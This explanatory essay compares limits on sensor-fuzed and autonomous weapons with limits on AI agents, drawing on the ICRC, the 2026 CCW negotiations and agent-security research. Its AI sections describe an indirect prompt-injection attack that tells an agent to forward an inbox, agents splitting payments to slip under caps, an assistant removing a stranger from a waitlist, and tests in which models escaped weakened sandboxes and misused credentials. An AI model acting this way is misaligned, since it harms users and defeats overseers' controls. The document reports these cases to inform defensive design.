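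The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit the types of target these weapons strike, how long and over what area they operate, how many strikes they make, and the situations in which armies use them. People would also have to supervise the weapons wherever feasible and be able to switch them off. A weapon that does not allow this would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, with self-deactivation as a back-up.

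Part of the argument depends on when an attack begins. One could say that it begins only when the sensors find a match, or that everything the weapon does after activation is a single attack. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, since that is when a person can still assess it. It points out that Amended Protocol II applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine, but acknowledges that views differ.

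If a two-hour patrol counted as one attack, its commander could weigh the total harm against the total advantage, and ten destroyed tanks might seem to outweigh one bus. The ICRC would allow this only for strikes that serve a common aim, such as hitting several radars to break through one air-defence system. Otherwise, each strike has to be proportionate on its own.

The paper requires "any and all possible strikes" to comply with the law, but it also refers to what users can reasonably foresee and what precautions are feasible. It can therefore be read as requiring less than certainty, which no commander has with any weapon. On that reading, a crew firing BONUS at tanks in open desert, with a recent report from the area, could meet the standard, but the same crew firing at a busy road junction probably could not.

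### Vehicles that are military only for a time

The law defines a military objective partly by what an object contributes to the fighting. Tanks, warships and military radars contribute by their nature. Other objects qualify only because of their location, their use or the enemy's plans for them. For example, a hotel is a military objective while troops are staying there, if attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

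This is a serious problem for any weapon that relies on a target profile. Suppose an army requisitions a civilian lorry to carry soldiers to the front. The lorry may be a lawful target on the way there, but it can become a civilian object again once the army returns it to its owner. Its shape, weight and engine heat stay the same, so a weapon working as designed could still identify it as a target and attack it unlawfully.

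The mismatch that Richard Moyes describes between a target profile and the intended targets can therefore grow during an attack. A profile for tanks can closely match the intended targets throughout, but with requisitioned lorries, the intended targets change while the profile stays the same.

Moyes suggests tighter control over where weapons with crude target profiles operate. Such a profile may be acceptable in a desert with no civilian traffic. Where soldiers and civilians use the same lorries, a more detailed profile would not help, because a lorry's shape and heat do not show who is inside.

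For this reason, the ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It also considers some uses indiscriminate under existing law, such as activating a weapon against troop carriers in an area where the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, or activating a weapon without knowing what else might set it off.

By this standard, BONUS, an anti-armour weapon, is easier to defend than the CBU-105, whose Skeets are also meant for soft-skinned vehicles. The Convention's exemption does not make this distinction. In a legal commentary that the ICRC quotes, "target object" means vehicles and equipment, not people. Even under that reading, a submunition designed to find buses could meet the criterion.

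The restriction would have a military disadvantage, because a requisitioned lorry full of soldiers can be a lawful and valuable target, and an army would have to attack it with a weapon that a person aims. This seems an acceptable disadvantage, since the person aiming might see that the soldiers had left. The restriction is also imperfect, because the crew of a tank may be trying to surrender when a submunition detects it.

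Both the ICRC and Moyes would ban autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains legal protection immediately, and there is no single agreed way to surrender. A sensor may produce similar readings for someone laying down a rifle and someone preparing to fire it. The ICRC and Moyes would also ban weapons whose users cannot understand what will trigger them. Moyes would extend the ban to weapons that can change their own conditions for using force, and the ICRC considers weapons that learn during an attack likely to be indiscriminate.

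### Area multiplied by time

A simple way to compare the exposure that two weapons create is to multiply the area each can attack by the time it stays active. A BONUS submunition searches about 0.032 square kilometres for roughly four seconds. Compare it with an imaginary armed drone that watches 100 square kilometres for two hours:

- BONUS: 0.032 km² × 4 s = 0.128 km²·s
- Drone: 100 km² × 7,200 s = 720,000 km²·s

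The drone's exposure is about 5.6 million times as great, because its area is 3,125 times as large and it stays active 1,800 times as long.

The product is a useful warning about relaxing both limits, but a poor measure of danger. Suppose each square kilometre contains one civilian lorry that fits the target profile. If all the lorries are parked, the BONUS submunition's search area contains 0.032 lorries on average and the drone's contains 100. That is only 3,125 times as many, because waiting longer does not add parked lorries.

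If the lorries drive at 40 km/h in random directions, the number that enter an area each hour is their density × speed × the area's perimeter ÷ π. Adding those already inside gives the following results for circular areas.

| Measure | BONUS submunition | Drone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area × time | 0.128 km²·s | 720,000 km²·s | 5.6 million |
| Average number of matching civilian lorries in the area at some point | 0.041 | About 1,000 | 24,000 |
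| Chance of at least one | 4% | Almost 100% | 25 |

For a drone with a single warhead, the last row matters most, because the drone can destroy only one lorry however many it sees. A drone with 20 missiles could do much more harm with the same exposure, so the number of strikes needs its own limit.

The example also shows that a limit can look strict but achieve very little. Halving the patrol to one hour halves the product, but about 550 matching lorries would still come within the area, and the chance of meeting at least one would be almost 100 per cent. To cut that chance to the BONUS submunition's 4 per cent, a two-hour patrol would need an area with 24,000 times fewer lorries. This supports the ICRC's demand that armies use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians.

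In practice, civilians are not spread evenly, so four seconds over the market-day traffic at al-Amar could be more dangerous than two hours over empty desert. The calculation also assumes the drone sees its whole area all the time, when a real one would probably scan it piece by piece.

In another respect, the product understates the difference, because it weights every second equally even though the commander's information gets older. At 40 km/h, a lorry travels 44 metres in four seconds and 80 kilometres in two hours. A commander who knows what is on the ground when BONUS starts searching knows nearly everything that could come within its reach. The drone's commander would have to know about traffic up to 80 kilometres away. But BONUS's advantage is smaller than it would be if only the four seconds counted, because the crew decides before firing and its information also ages while the shell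 flies to the target.

### The exemption as a baseline

The ICRC cites the exemption for sensor-fuzed munitions, along with the rules on mines and incendiary weapons, as an "indicative baseline" for regulating autonomous weapons. Its summary of the exemption omits the 4 kg minimum weight, which is reasonable because a minimum weight has no obvious purpose for a drone.

The ICRC holds that features such as a sensor-based fuze or a self-deactivation mechanism do not by themselves fulfil the duty of precaution. This duty depends on the circumstances of each attack, which a designer cannot know. If a commander learns that refugees have started using a road, the law requires the commander to call off the attack where that is still feasible, even if a timer will switch the weapon off an hour later.

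Attackers also have to consider the other weapons available to them. According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse them from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. If an army could instead use a missile whose operator watches the target and can divert it at the last moment, the law may require it to do so. The law may also require a different weapon if an autonomous one would make it impossible to warn civilians in advance.

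This does not automatically count against sensor-fuzed munitions. A crew cannot recall a BONUS shell, but it cannot recall an ordinary shell either. If the only alternative is a barrage of ordinary artillery, a BONUS shell may be the more careful choice, because its two submunitions hold fire when they find no matching target. The law requires comparing the options available at the time, and a weapon that meets all five of the Convention's criteria may compare well or badly with the alternatives.

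When an army chooses between autonomous weapons, the duty of precaution may require it to pick the one that its user can switch off quickly. Where no user can intervene, the ICRC's legal analysis calls for an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up self-deactivation feature. Its final list of proposed treaty rules omits the back-up, which looks like a mistake given how often self-destruction failed in the Norwegian M85 trial.

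Existing law covers one gap in the exemption, which is that new software could extend the target profile of the guided SMArt rocket without changing its status under the Convention. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. The ICRC says that states must repeat this review if a modification changes how the weapon functions or what effects it has. But each state reviews its own weapons, and outsiders rarely see the results.

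### The case for existing law and national rules

Some governments accept that the three duties apply to autonomous weapons but see no need for a treaty. In September 2026, Russia told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said that autonomous weapons could help reduce the harm of war, and that states should decide for themselves how people control these weapons. The United States also largely prefers national controls, according to *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the website Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by *The Guardian*.

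This position has a serious argument behind it. If commanders must assess every possible strike, activating a weapon over an area too large to assess is already unlawful. A treaty that repeats this rule would add little, and one with fixed technical limits could become obsolete or ban a weapon that would have spared civilians.

The ICRC replies that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, so writing them down would make the law clearer. It also concedes that existing law does not answer every question. Some of its proposals would go beyond existing law. For example, proportionality allows an attack that is likely to cause some civilian harm, while the ICRC would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether. Opponents are right to call that a new restriction, but it may still be a good one.

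The best-known national rule is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires designers to make autonomous weapons that can complete their engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further instructions from its operator. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

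This is a real engineered limit on scope and duration, and the directive also requires realistic testing. But it sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres. The hypothetical two-hour patrol over 100 square kilometres would meet the time and area requirement if the commander intended that. The directive does not cover mines, for which the United States has separate rules.

A country can put a national rule into effect without waiting for others, and the rule applies to the engineers who design its weapons. But a national rule is easier to abandon than a treaty, as the American reversals on cluster munitions and mines show. Countries can also leave treaties, as Lithuania has done twice, but withdrawal is public and requires notice.

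### What the Geneva draft contained

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023, they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether the instrument would be binding.

Most of the ICRC's proposed limits appear in some form in the *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a working draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The group had provisionally agreed on the wording, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was agreed.

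| Limit | Exemption for sensor-fuzed munitions | ICRC proposal | Draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | A "single target object" for each submunition | Only objects that are military by nature, never people | Limit target types and restrict use to "military objects" |
| Duration | No deadline | Limited, no figure | Limited, no figure |
| Area | No limit | Limited, no figure | A "defined perimeter", no size |
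| Number of strikes | Fewer than ten submunitions per munition | Limited, no figure | Limited, no figure |
| Civilians nearby | No rule | Use only where there are none | Reduce the likelihood of harm |
| Switching off | Electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation | Human intervention where feasible, otherwise an automatic mechanism | Timely deactivation "and/or" an automatic mechanism |

The draft covers more than the exemption does, particularly on area, but its wording is looser. It states that using a weapon is prohibited if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, but the measures in the table are only things that states "should" do. The phrase "and/or" would let a designer provide a self-destruct timer without any means for a person to intervene. "Military objects" could also include a requisitioned lorry, because the draft does not say "by nature".

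None of the three columns gives a maximum duration. A BONUS submunition that searches for four seconds and a drone that patrols for two hours can both have a "limited" duration. States can agree on figures, as they did for scattered anti-personnel mines in Amended Protocol II. For autonomous weapons, negotiators could set different figures for different types rather than one for all, because a ship's defensive gun may need to stay switched on for days.

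Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning in real time, without human intervention. The exemption has no such requirement. This limit would address Moyes's concern about weapons that alter their conditions for using force. A sensor-fuzed submunition with a fixed target profile would comply easily, while a drone that updates its profile in flight might not.

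The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after further changes. Austria told the United Nations meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks, but described it as a sufficient basis for negotiations. The December draft is therefore good evidence of what the experts had provisionally accepted by then, but not of what every government was willing to accept.

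Governments could read the same text differently, as Turkey's closing statement in a United Nations transcript shows. Turkey said that the elements created no new legal obligations, even where they used the word "must", and did not require constant human control. It also said that a weapon could act autonomously within mission parameters that a person had authorised. On that reading, a person could authorise a weapon to operate over a very large area for a very long time.

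Even the definition of an autonomous weapon was contentious. In August, the ICRC (2026) had urged states not to weaken the July draft's version, because all the other provisions depended on it. At the closing session, the chair said that the definition was based on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose. He distinguished a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets from which the weapon selects.

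This distinction could matter for sensor-fuzed munitions. A crew may fire BONUS at a tank column that a spotter has identified, or at whatever armour is in a valley. The second use is clearly autonomous under the chair's explanation. Someone could argue that the first is not, although the submunition still searches in the same way and selects which vehicle to hit. The emphasis on capability suggests that both uses are covered.

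### The review conference of November 2026

The 1980 convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. More than 70 states had supported using the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Brazil, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. Ireland proposed 25 days of talks in 2027. Bot Mutiny reported that Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed to a timetable for a binding agreement.

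*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the text's wording changed during the week, though Løvold clearly favours a treaty. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, its supporters had retreated to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

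The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but says Russia made the final objections.

The decision leaves the three legal duties in force, along with whatever limits each country sets for itself. It does not require any country to restrict the area, duration or targets of an autonomous weapon. Because the next stage also works by consensus, any one of the 128 parties can block such a requirement.

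Supporters could negotiate outside the Geneva talks, as Løvold urges and as Norway and its partners did for cluster munitions in 2007. Those negotiations produced precise criteria within 15 months, but the United States and Russia stayed out. If France or Germany joined a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way, it could limit what they build, but the governments that resisted in Geneva could still set their own limits.

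## How the same limits are built for AI agents

While governments negotiate limits for weapons, companies are already setting them for AI agents that read their email, edit their files and pay their bills. These companies have an advantage over weapons designers, who must build every limit into the submunition itself. An AI agent acts through other systems, such as a mail server or a bank, and each of them can reject a request.

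An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies details such as an email address and a message. The software then carries out the request. Since the agent affects the outside world only through these calls, a separate program can check each one before it runs.

### Instructions and outside checks

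The simplest way to limit an agent is to tell it what not to do. But the model receives that instruction as text, mixed with all the other text it processes, some of which may come from an attacker.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. The tasks are to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains a planted line telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model may treat that line as part of its task, even if the user has told it to keep the inbox private.

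Progent puts a checker between the agent and its tools. In the example, its rules let the agent read 20 recent emails and post to one Slack account. No rule lets it send email, so the checker blocks the attempt to forward the inbox. The checker examines only the tool call, so its decision doesn't depend on what led the model to make the call.

The same reasoning applies to money. A user could give an agent a credit card number and tell it to keep to a budget. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends that the agent book through a service that stores the card securely and can enforce a spending limit.

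Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives companies similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It recommends blocking a tool over telling the agent not to use it, especially for riskier actions. But IMDA accepts that another model can be the better safeguard when fixed rules cannot capture a risk, such as harmful content.

### Scope and target class

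Scope is the easiest limit to build, because computer systems have controlled access to files and accounts for decades. If a company makes a folder read-only for an agent, the operating system rejects the agent's attempts to change files in it. A database or online service can restrict the agent's account in the same way. IMDA advises companies to give each agent only the tools and data its task requires, and no more access than the person authorising it has. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent.

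Limiting the target class requires finer rules, because the same tool can do harmless and harmful things. A Progent rule can therefore cover the details of a call as well as the tool's name, for example by allowing Slack messages to only one account. The checker blocks any call that matches no rule, much as a sensor-fuzed submunition does not fire when nothing matches its target profile. Matching is more reliable for the agent, since an account is either on the list or not, while a heat reading may come from a tank or a lorry. But an approved account is still a proxy criterion, because it does not show that the message is true or that the recipient should see it.

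Writing such rules by hand for every task would take longer than doing many of the tasks. South and colleagues suggest that users describe the limits in ordinary language, such as allowing access to one project's folders but not to financial ones. A model then translates the description into formal rules, which the user checks.

Progent also uses a model to write rules and to update them as the agent gets more information. In the email example, the agent at first has permission only to search for the message with the task list. Once it has read the list, the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Progent then uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. Progent automatically applies updates that narrow the rules, but updates that widen them need approval. In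 one set of tests, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval.

This procedure covers a case that the exemption for sensor-fuzed munitions ignores, a software update that widens the target class. But its protection depends on who approves each expansion. Users can set Progent to approve them all automatically, and then an attacker who misleads the model can also widen the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that people make mistakes when they write rules, and that a checker for tool calls doesn't stop an attack that makes the agent give its user a false answer.

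Limits can also disappear when one system translates them for another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues the agent a general permission to send mail. The mail server accepts this permission as valid and would deliver anything to anyone. This one bad translation removes the limits on both recipient and content, a common-cause failure that testing the mail server alone would not reveal.

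### Caps on spending and actions

A cap needs a counter that the agent cannot reset and that all agents working on the task share. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent with permission to buy one item. It delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Each obeys its own limit, but the user gets two items. The Convention's limit of nine submunitions has the same weakness because it applies to each munition separately.

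The remedy is to make each agent reserve part of the shared allowance before it buys. The system must check what remains and make the reservation in a single step, or two agents could both claim the last item.

A lost reply can also cause an agent to buy the same item twice. If the agent places an order and hears nothing back, it may try again even though the shop received the first order. Ordinary software deals with this by attaching the same reference number to each attempt, so the shop can recognise a repeat. But an AI agent may respond to the silence by splitting the order or going to another shop, and then the reference number no longer prevents a duplicate purchase.

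A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, shows how a cap can work. According to IMDA, the human resources director issues a new authorisation before each monthly run, capping the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware outside the agent checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything beyond it. The case study comes from the company itself, so it is better evidence of the design than of how well it works.

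### Credentials that expire

South and colleagues propose a delegation token for AI agents, a digital credential that gives an agent permission to use a system on a user's behalf. It is based on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people, for example, give a calendar app access to their airline bookings. The user signs the token, which identifies the user and the agent and can set out what the agent may do. It should also carry an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. The service checks the token before granting access.

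A token's expiry, like a munition's timer, takes effect without any further decision. Revocation can stop an agent sooner, but someone has to notice the problem and every service involved has to be told. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. A short lifetime is a useful backup, like a submunition battery that runs down and disables the weapon when self-destruction has failed.

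It is even safer never to give the agent the credential, because then the agent cannot copy or leak it. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary keeps the credential and makes approved requests on the agent's behalf.

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its international partners published the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. According to CyberScoop, it recommends using short-lived credentials and having system designers, not the agents, decide which actions need human approval. IMDA likewise recommends limiting an agent's authority to a set time or session and preventing the agent from transferring it.

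Detailed standards are less advanced. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The institute's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), still invites comments to help decide the project's scope.

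A flat battery disables the whole submunition, but an agent whose credential for one service expires keeps running and can use any other credentials it holds. To switch off the agent, someone has to shut down the computer environment it runs in or set that environment to shut down automatically.

### Isolated environments

A sandbox is an isolated part of a computer system with little or no access to anything outside it. The operating system or the network enforces the boundary. This matters most when an agent can write and run its own programs. A checker for tool calls may receive only a request to run a program, but that program could read hundreds of files and send them elsewhere. In a sandbox without those files or an internet connection, the program can do neither.

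Developers can also apply limits to particular parts of the system. Among the tools that Zhou and Zhang survey, ceLLMate intercepts the web requests of agents that use a browser, and AgentBound confines the programs that supply an agent's tools. Terminal 3 keeps salaries and bank details inside its secure hardware. The payroll agent receives only reference codes for employees, so even a successful attack on the agent could not make it reveal those details.

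Isolation is especially important for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Listing the permitted tools barely limits such an agent, because its one tool, the computer, can do almost anything. But a completely isolated agent couldn't book a flight or answer an email. It needs some outside connections, and each one needs its own limits because it lets the agent affect the outside world.

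### A payment agent with a 10,000-euro limit

Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices for two hours. The agent may pay only listed suppliers, at most 500 euros at a time, and may make no more than 20 payments. The greatest direct loss is

20 payments × €500 = €10,000.

The company's payment service enforces all four limits. It compares the account number with the list, checks the amount, counts the payments and rejects the credential after two hours.

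| Limit removed | Greatest direct loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | €10,000 | Only listed suppliers can receive money |
| Supplier list | €10,000 | Anyone can receive money, including a thief |
| €500 per payment | The whole account balance | One payment can empty the account |
| 20 payments | €3.6 million, at one payment a second | The agent can make 7,200 payments in two hours |
| Two hours | €10,000 | Someone who steals the credential can use it months later |

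The caps on the size and number of payments limit spending, because two hours alone would barely restrict an agent this fast. The time limit keeps the payments close in time to someone's last check of the supplier list and the invoices, just as a submunition's short search keeps a strike close in time to the commander's last information.

The calculation assumes that the payment service counts correctly. If two copies of the agent each have their own allowance of 20 payments, the possible loss doubles to 20,000 euros. Lost confirmations can also break the limit. If three of the first 20 payments go through but their confirmations never arrive, a service that counts only confirmed payments would allow three more, for a total of 11,500 euros. The service should count each payment when it accepts the request, and restore the allowance only after verifying that the payment failed.

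A cruder safeguard is to give the agent a separate account holding 10,000 euros, with no overdraft. The agent and its copies then cannot spend more than that in total, however many times they try, even if the counter is wrong.

### What the limit misses

The agent can still misspend up to 10,000 euros, for example by paying the same invoice twice or paying a listed supplier for goods that never arrived. The limit caps the loss from such mistakes but doesn't make them less likely. The protection also depends on who can change the supplier list. If the agent can edit a supplier's bank details, or a fraudster can trick an employee into doing so, the payment service could approve transfers to the wrong account.

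The calculation leaves out payments that the agent fails to make. An agent that uses its 20 payments on the wrong invoices may leave an insurance premium unpaid. If the policy lapses before a fire, the loss could be far more than 10,000 euros.

The agent must also read invoices, and perhaps contracts, to know what to pay. If it sends them to an outside service for analysis, it discloses their contents without spending anything. Zhou and Zhang treat this disclosure as a separate decision that needs its own permission, because revoking access later does not take back information someone has already received. Even a permitted payment can leak data if the agent puts confidential details in the reference field. Preventing this means controlling the content of every outgoing message or keeping confidential data away from the agent.

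An agent's actions can take effect after its credential expires. If the payment service allows standing orders, the agent could use its two hours to set up 20 monthly orders of 500 euros, which would cost 120,000 euros over a year. The company can avoid this by permitting only single, immediate payments. An order submitted in the last minute may also go through later, because cancelling a credential does not cancel requests that a service has already accepted.

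If the payment agent asks a second agent to check invoices, that agent may keep working after the payment agent's credential has expired. Some tokens prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it has, and the company can make the second agent's credential expire no later than the first's. Neither measure deletes copies of invoices that the second agent has already saved.

### How an AI agent differs from a munition

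A BONUS submunition performs one task, and its designers know every action it can take. But an AI agent usually receives a goal and chooses the steps. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the minimum permissions for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

Zhou and Zhang add that the necessary permissions depend on the plan. An agent writing a report might analyse a few approved records on the company's own computers, or send a larger set to an outside service. The second plan may not work without all of its permissions, but the task does not need them if the first plan gives an equally good report. Checking permissions only after the agent has chosen a plan misses this. They suggest first looking for a plan that works within the permissions already granted.

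Agents also differ from sensor-fuzed munitions in how their harm lasts. A submunition that works properly leaves nothing that can act later, so the lingering danger comes from duds. Even an agent that works properly can leave behind altered records, signed contracts and messages that people have already read. It can also leave something closer to a dud, such as a forgotten credential or scheduled task that still works months later.

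The price of sensor-fuzed shells helps limit how many an army fires, but starting another copy of an AI agent may cost very little. Companies therefore need limits that apply to all copies of an agent combined.

The most important difference is that an AI agent can plan around an obstacle. When a submunition finds no match, it does not look for another way to destroy a vehicle. When Progent blocks a call, it returns an explanation so that the agent can adjust and continue with the task. This is useful if the agent finds a legitimate alternative, but it may find one that defeats the purpose of the limit. The payment agent could split a 1,200-euro invoice into payments of 500, 500 and 200 euros. Each payment is within the cap, though the company may have wanted a person to approve anything over 500 euros. A limit on total payments to each supplier would stop this. ASD (2026) cites an assistant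 that, without its user's explicit approval, removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get the user a place.

Planning also changes how engineers should calculate reliability. A battery is no more likely to go flat, or a fuze to jam, because another safeguard has worked. But an agent that meets one block may try other routes until one succeeds, so a gap that would rarely cause a failure by chance can cause one nearly every time. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards would then greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail, even if no single fault disabled them all.

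Software also has advantages. A company can record every tool call, correct a faulty rule the same day and stop an agent halfway through a task, while a gun crew cannot recall a shell. Testing is also far cheaper than dropping hundreds of bombs, because a company can run trial payments through a test account. The tests still have to include the unusual invoices and deliberate attacks the agent will meet in real use.

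### Can a tightly limited agent still be useful?

People use agents partly to handle situations they did not foresee, which is difficult if the agent may do only what someone listed in advance. The user in the Progent example did not know which tools the task list would require, and an agent that could only search for the email would never have finished. South and colleagues acknowledge that formal rules suit files and accounts better than open-ended tasks. Asking the user to approve every exception does not solve the problem, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

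Stability Solutions, a company in IMDA's case studies, gives its internal agents as much information as possible so that they can, for example, warn engineers that a planned upgrade would disrupt a marketing campaign. An agent confined to engineering files could not do this. The company gives only selected data to another agent, which talks to outsiders. This difference is sensible, though the internal agents' wide access would make a successful attack on them more damaging.

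The best reply to the objection is that limits can start narrow and widen in stages. Zhou and Zhang suggest doing this within a single task by letting an agent explore with limited access before it settles on a plan. The agent can then request any extra permission separately, when the user can see what the permission is for.

Companies can also widen limits between tasks. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by the severity of a possible mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60 per cent, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the riskiest 10 per cent, which include security changes, though Dayos may reconsider some of them as safeguards improve. ASD (2026)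 advises organisations to introduce agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, ASD also advises increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

This approach works only if success at one stage is good evidence about the next. Suppose the payment agent makes 1,000 independent payments of 500 euros without an error. The company can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent, so the average loss should be less than 1.50 euros per payment, even if every error loses the full amount. At the same error rate, payments of 50,000 euros could lose up to 150 euros each on average. But the error rate may be higher for large invoices, because they may be less routine and they give fraudsters more reason to attack. Governments similarly went wrong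 when they assumed that the M85 would perform in war as it had in trials.

Extra permissions should also expire. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs new approval each session to edit files, but approval to run a particular command can last for the whole project. Permanent approvals save time, but they accumulate, so an agent that starts with narrow limits can end up with very wide ones. If a company raises the payment cap for one afternoon, the old limit should return automatically that evening.

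## How well AI agents keep within their limits in tests and in use

A test of an AI agent's limits has to measure both the harm they prevent and the useful work they block, because a checker that blocked every tool call would prevent all harm but make the agent useless.

A checker that wrongly blocks even a small share of harmless actions can interrupt a lot of work. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a checker blocks 95 per cent of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It stops nine or ten harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so more than 90 per cent of its blocks interrupt legitimate work. If a task takes 50 harmless actions, the checker has about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of blocking at least one of them, and many users would switch off a checker that interrupted their tasks that often.

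The American company Anthropic releases its most capable Claude model in two versions: Fable, which is generally available, and Mythos, which is mainly for vetted organisations. Automatic filters block high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to Fable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, the filters also block some harmless requests because the company wanted a wide safety margin.

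*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests of Fable 5.2 recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks. Anthropic says the new filters are as robust as the old ones. If they stop as many harmful requests in similar traffic, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. But laxer filters would also produce fewer blocks, so separate tests of robustness are needed to support Anthropic's claim. Anthropic passes blocked requests to another Claude model, so a block doesn't always prevent the user from completing a task.

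### Routine tasks in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic also tests what its models do when a limit is faulty. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, did so in 3.3 per cent, and the older Mythos 5 in 39 per cent.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of this kind. Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese site DoNews. Each scenario gives the agent a routine maintenance job and places something useful outside the sandbox, such as a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The job description may stress urgency or ask the agent to search for something, but it never tells the agent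 to leave or authorises it to do so. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first to protect real systems.

Siren records whether the agent reaches outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether it had reasonable authority to do so. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. They used outside resources without reasonable authority in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) describes such unauthorised use as misusing credentials or files left within the agent's reach.

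The 21 to 32 per cent range is the most relevant to sandbox design because it shows how often an agent may cross a weak boundary when doing so would help with its job. The lower figures better indicate how often misconduct follows.

Siren's figures are lower than Pogorelec's for the same models. Siren counts only unjustified use of outside credentials or files, while Pogorelec may count any use. The scenarios may also have differed.

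The newest models clearly did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic has not fully established why. Its researchers think training on boundaries may have helped. Until they know the cause, they cannot be sure the next model will keep the improvement.

Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 per cent when the researchers described the sandbox and its restrictions and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2 per cent or less, but a 2 per cent rate still means about 20 attempts in 1,000 similarly tempting tasks. Repairing the sandbox would close the gap whatever the agent did, and Anthropic says its other measures are no substitute for this.

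The researchers then added a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check that each command fits the user's intentions. With all three measures, five models never used outside resources without proper authority, and Mythos 5 did so in 0.1 per cent of scenarios.

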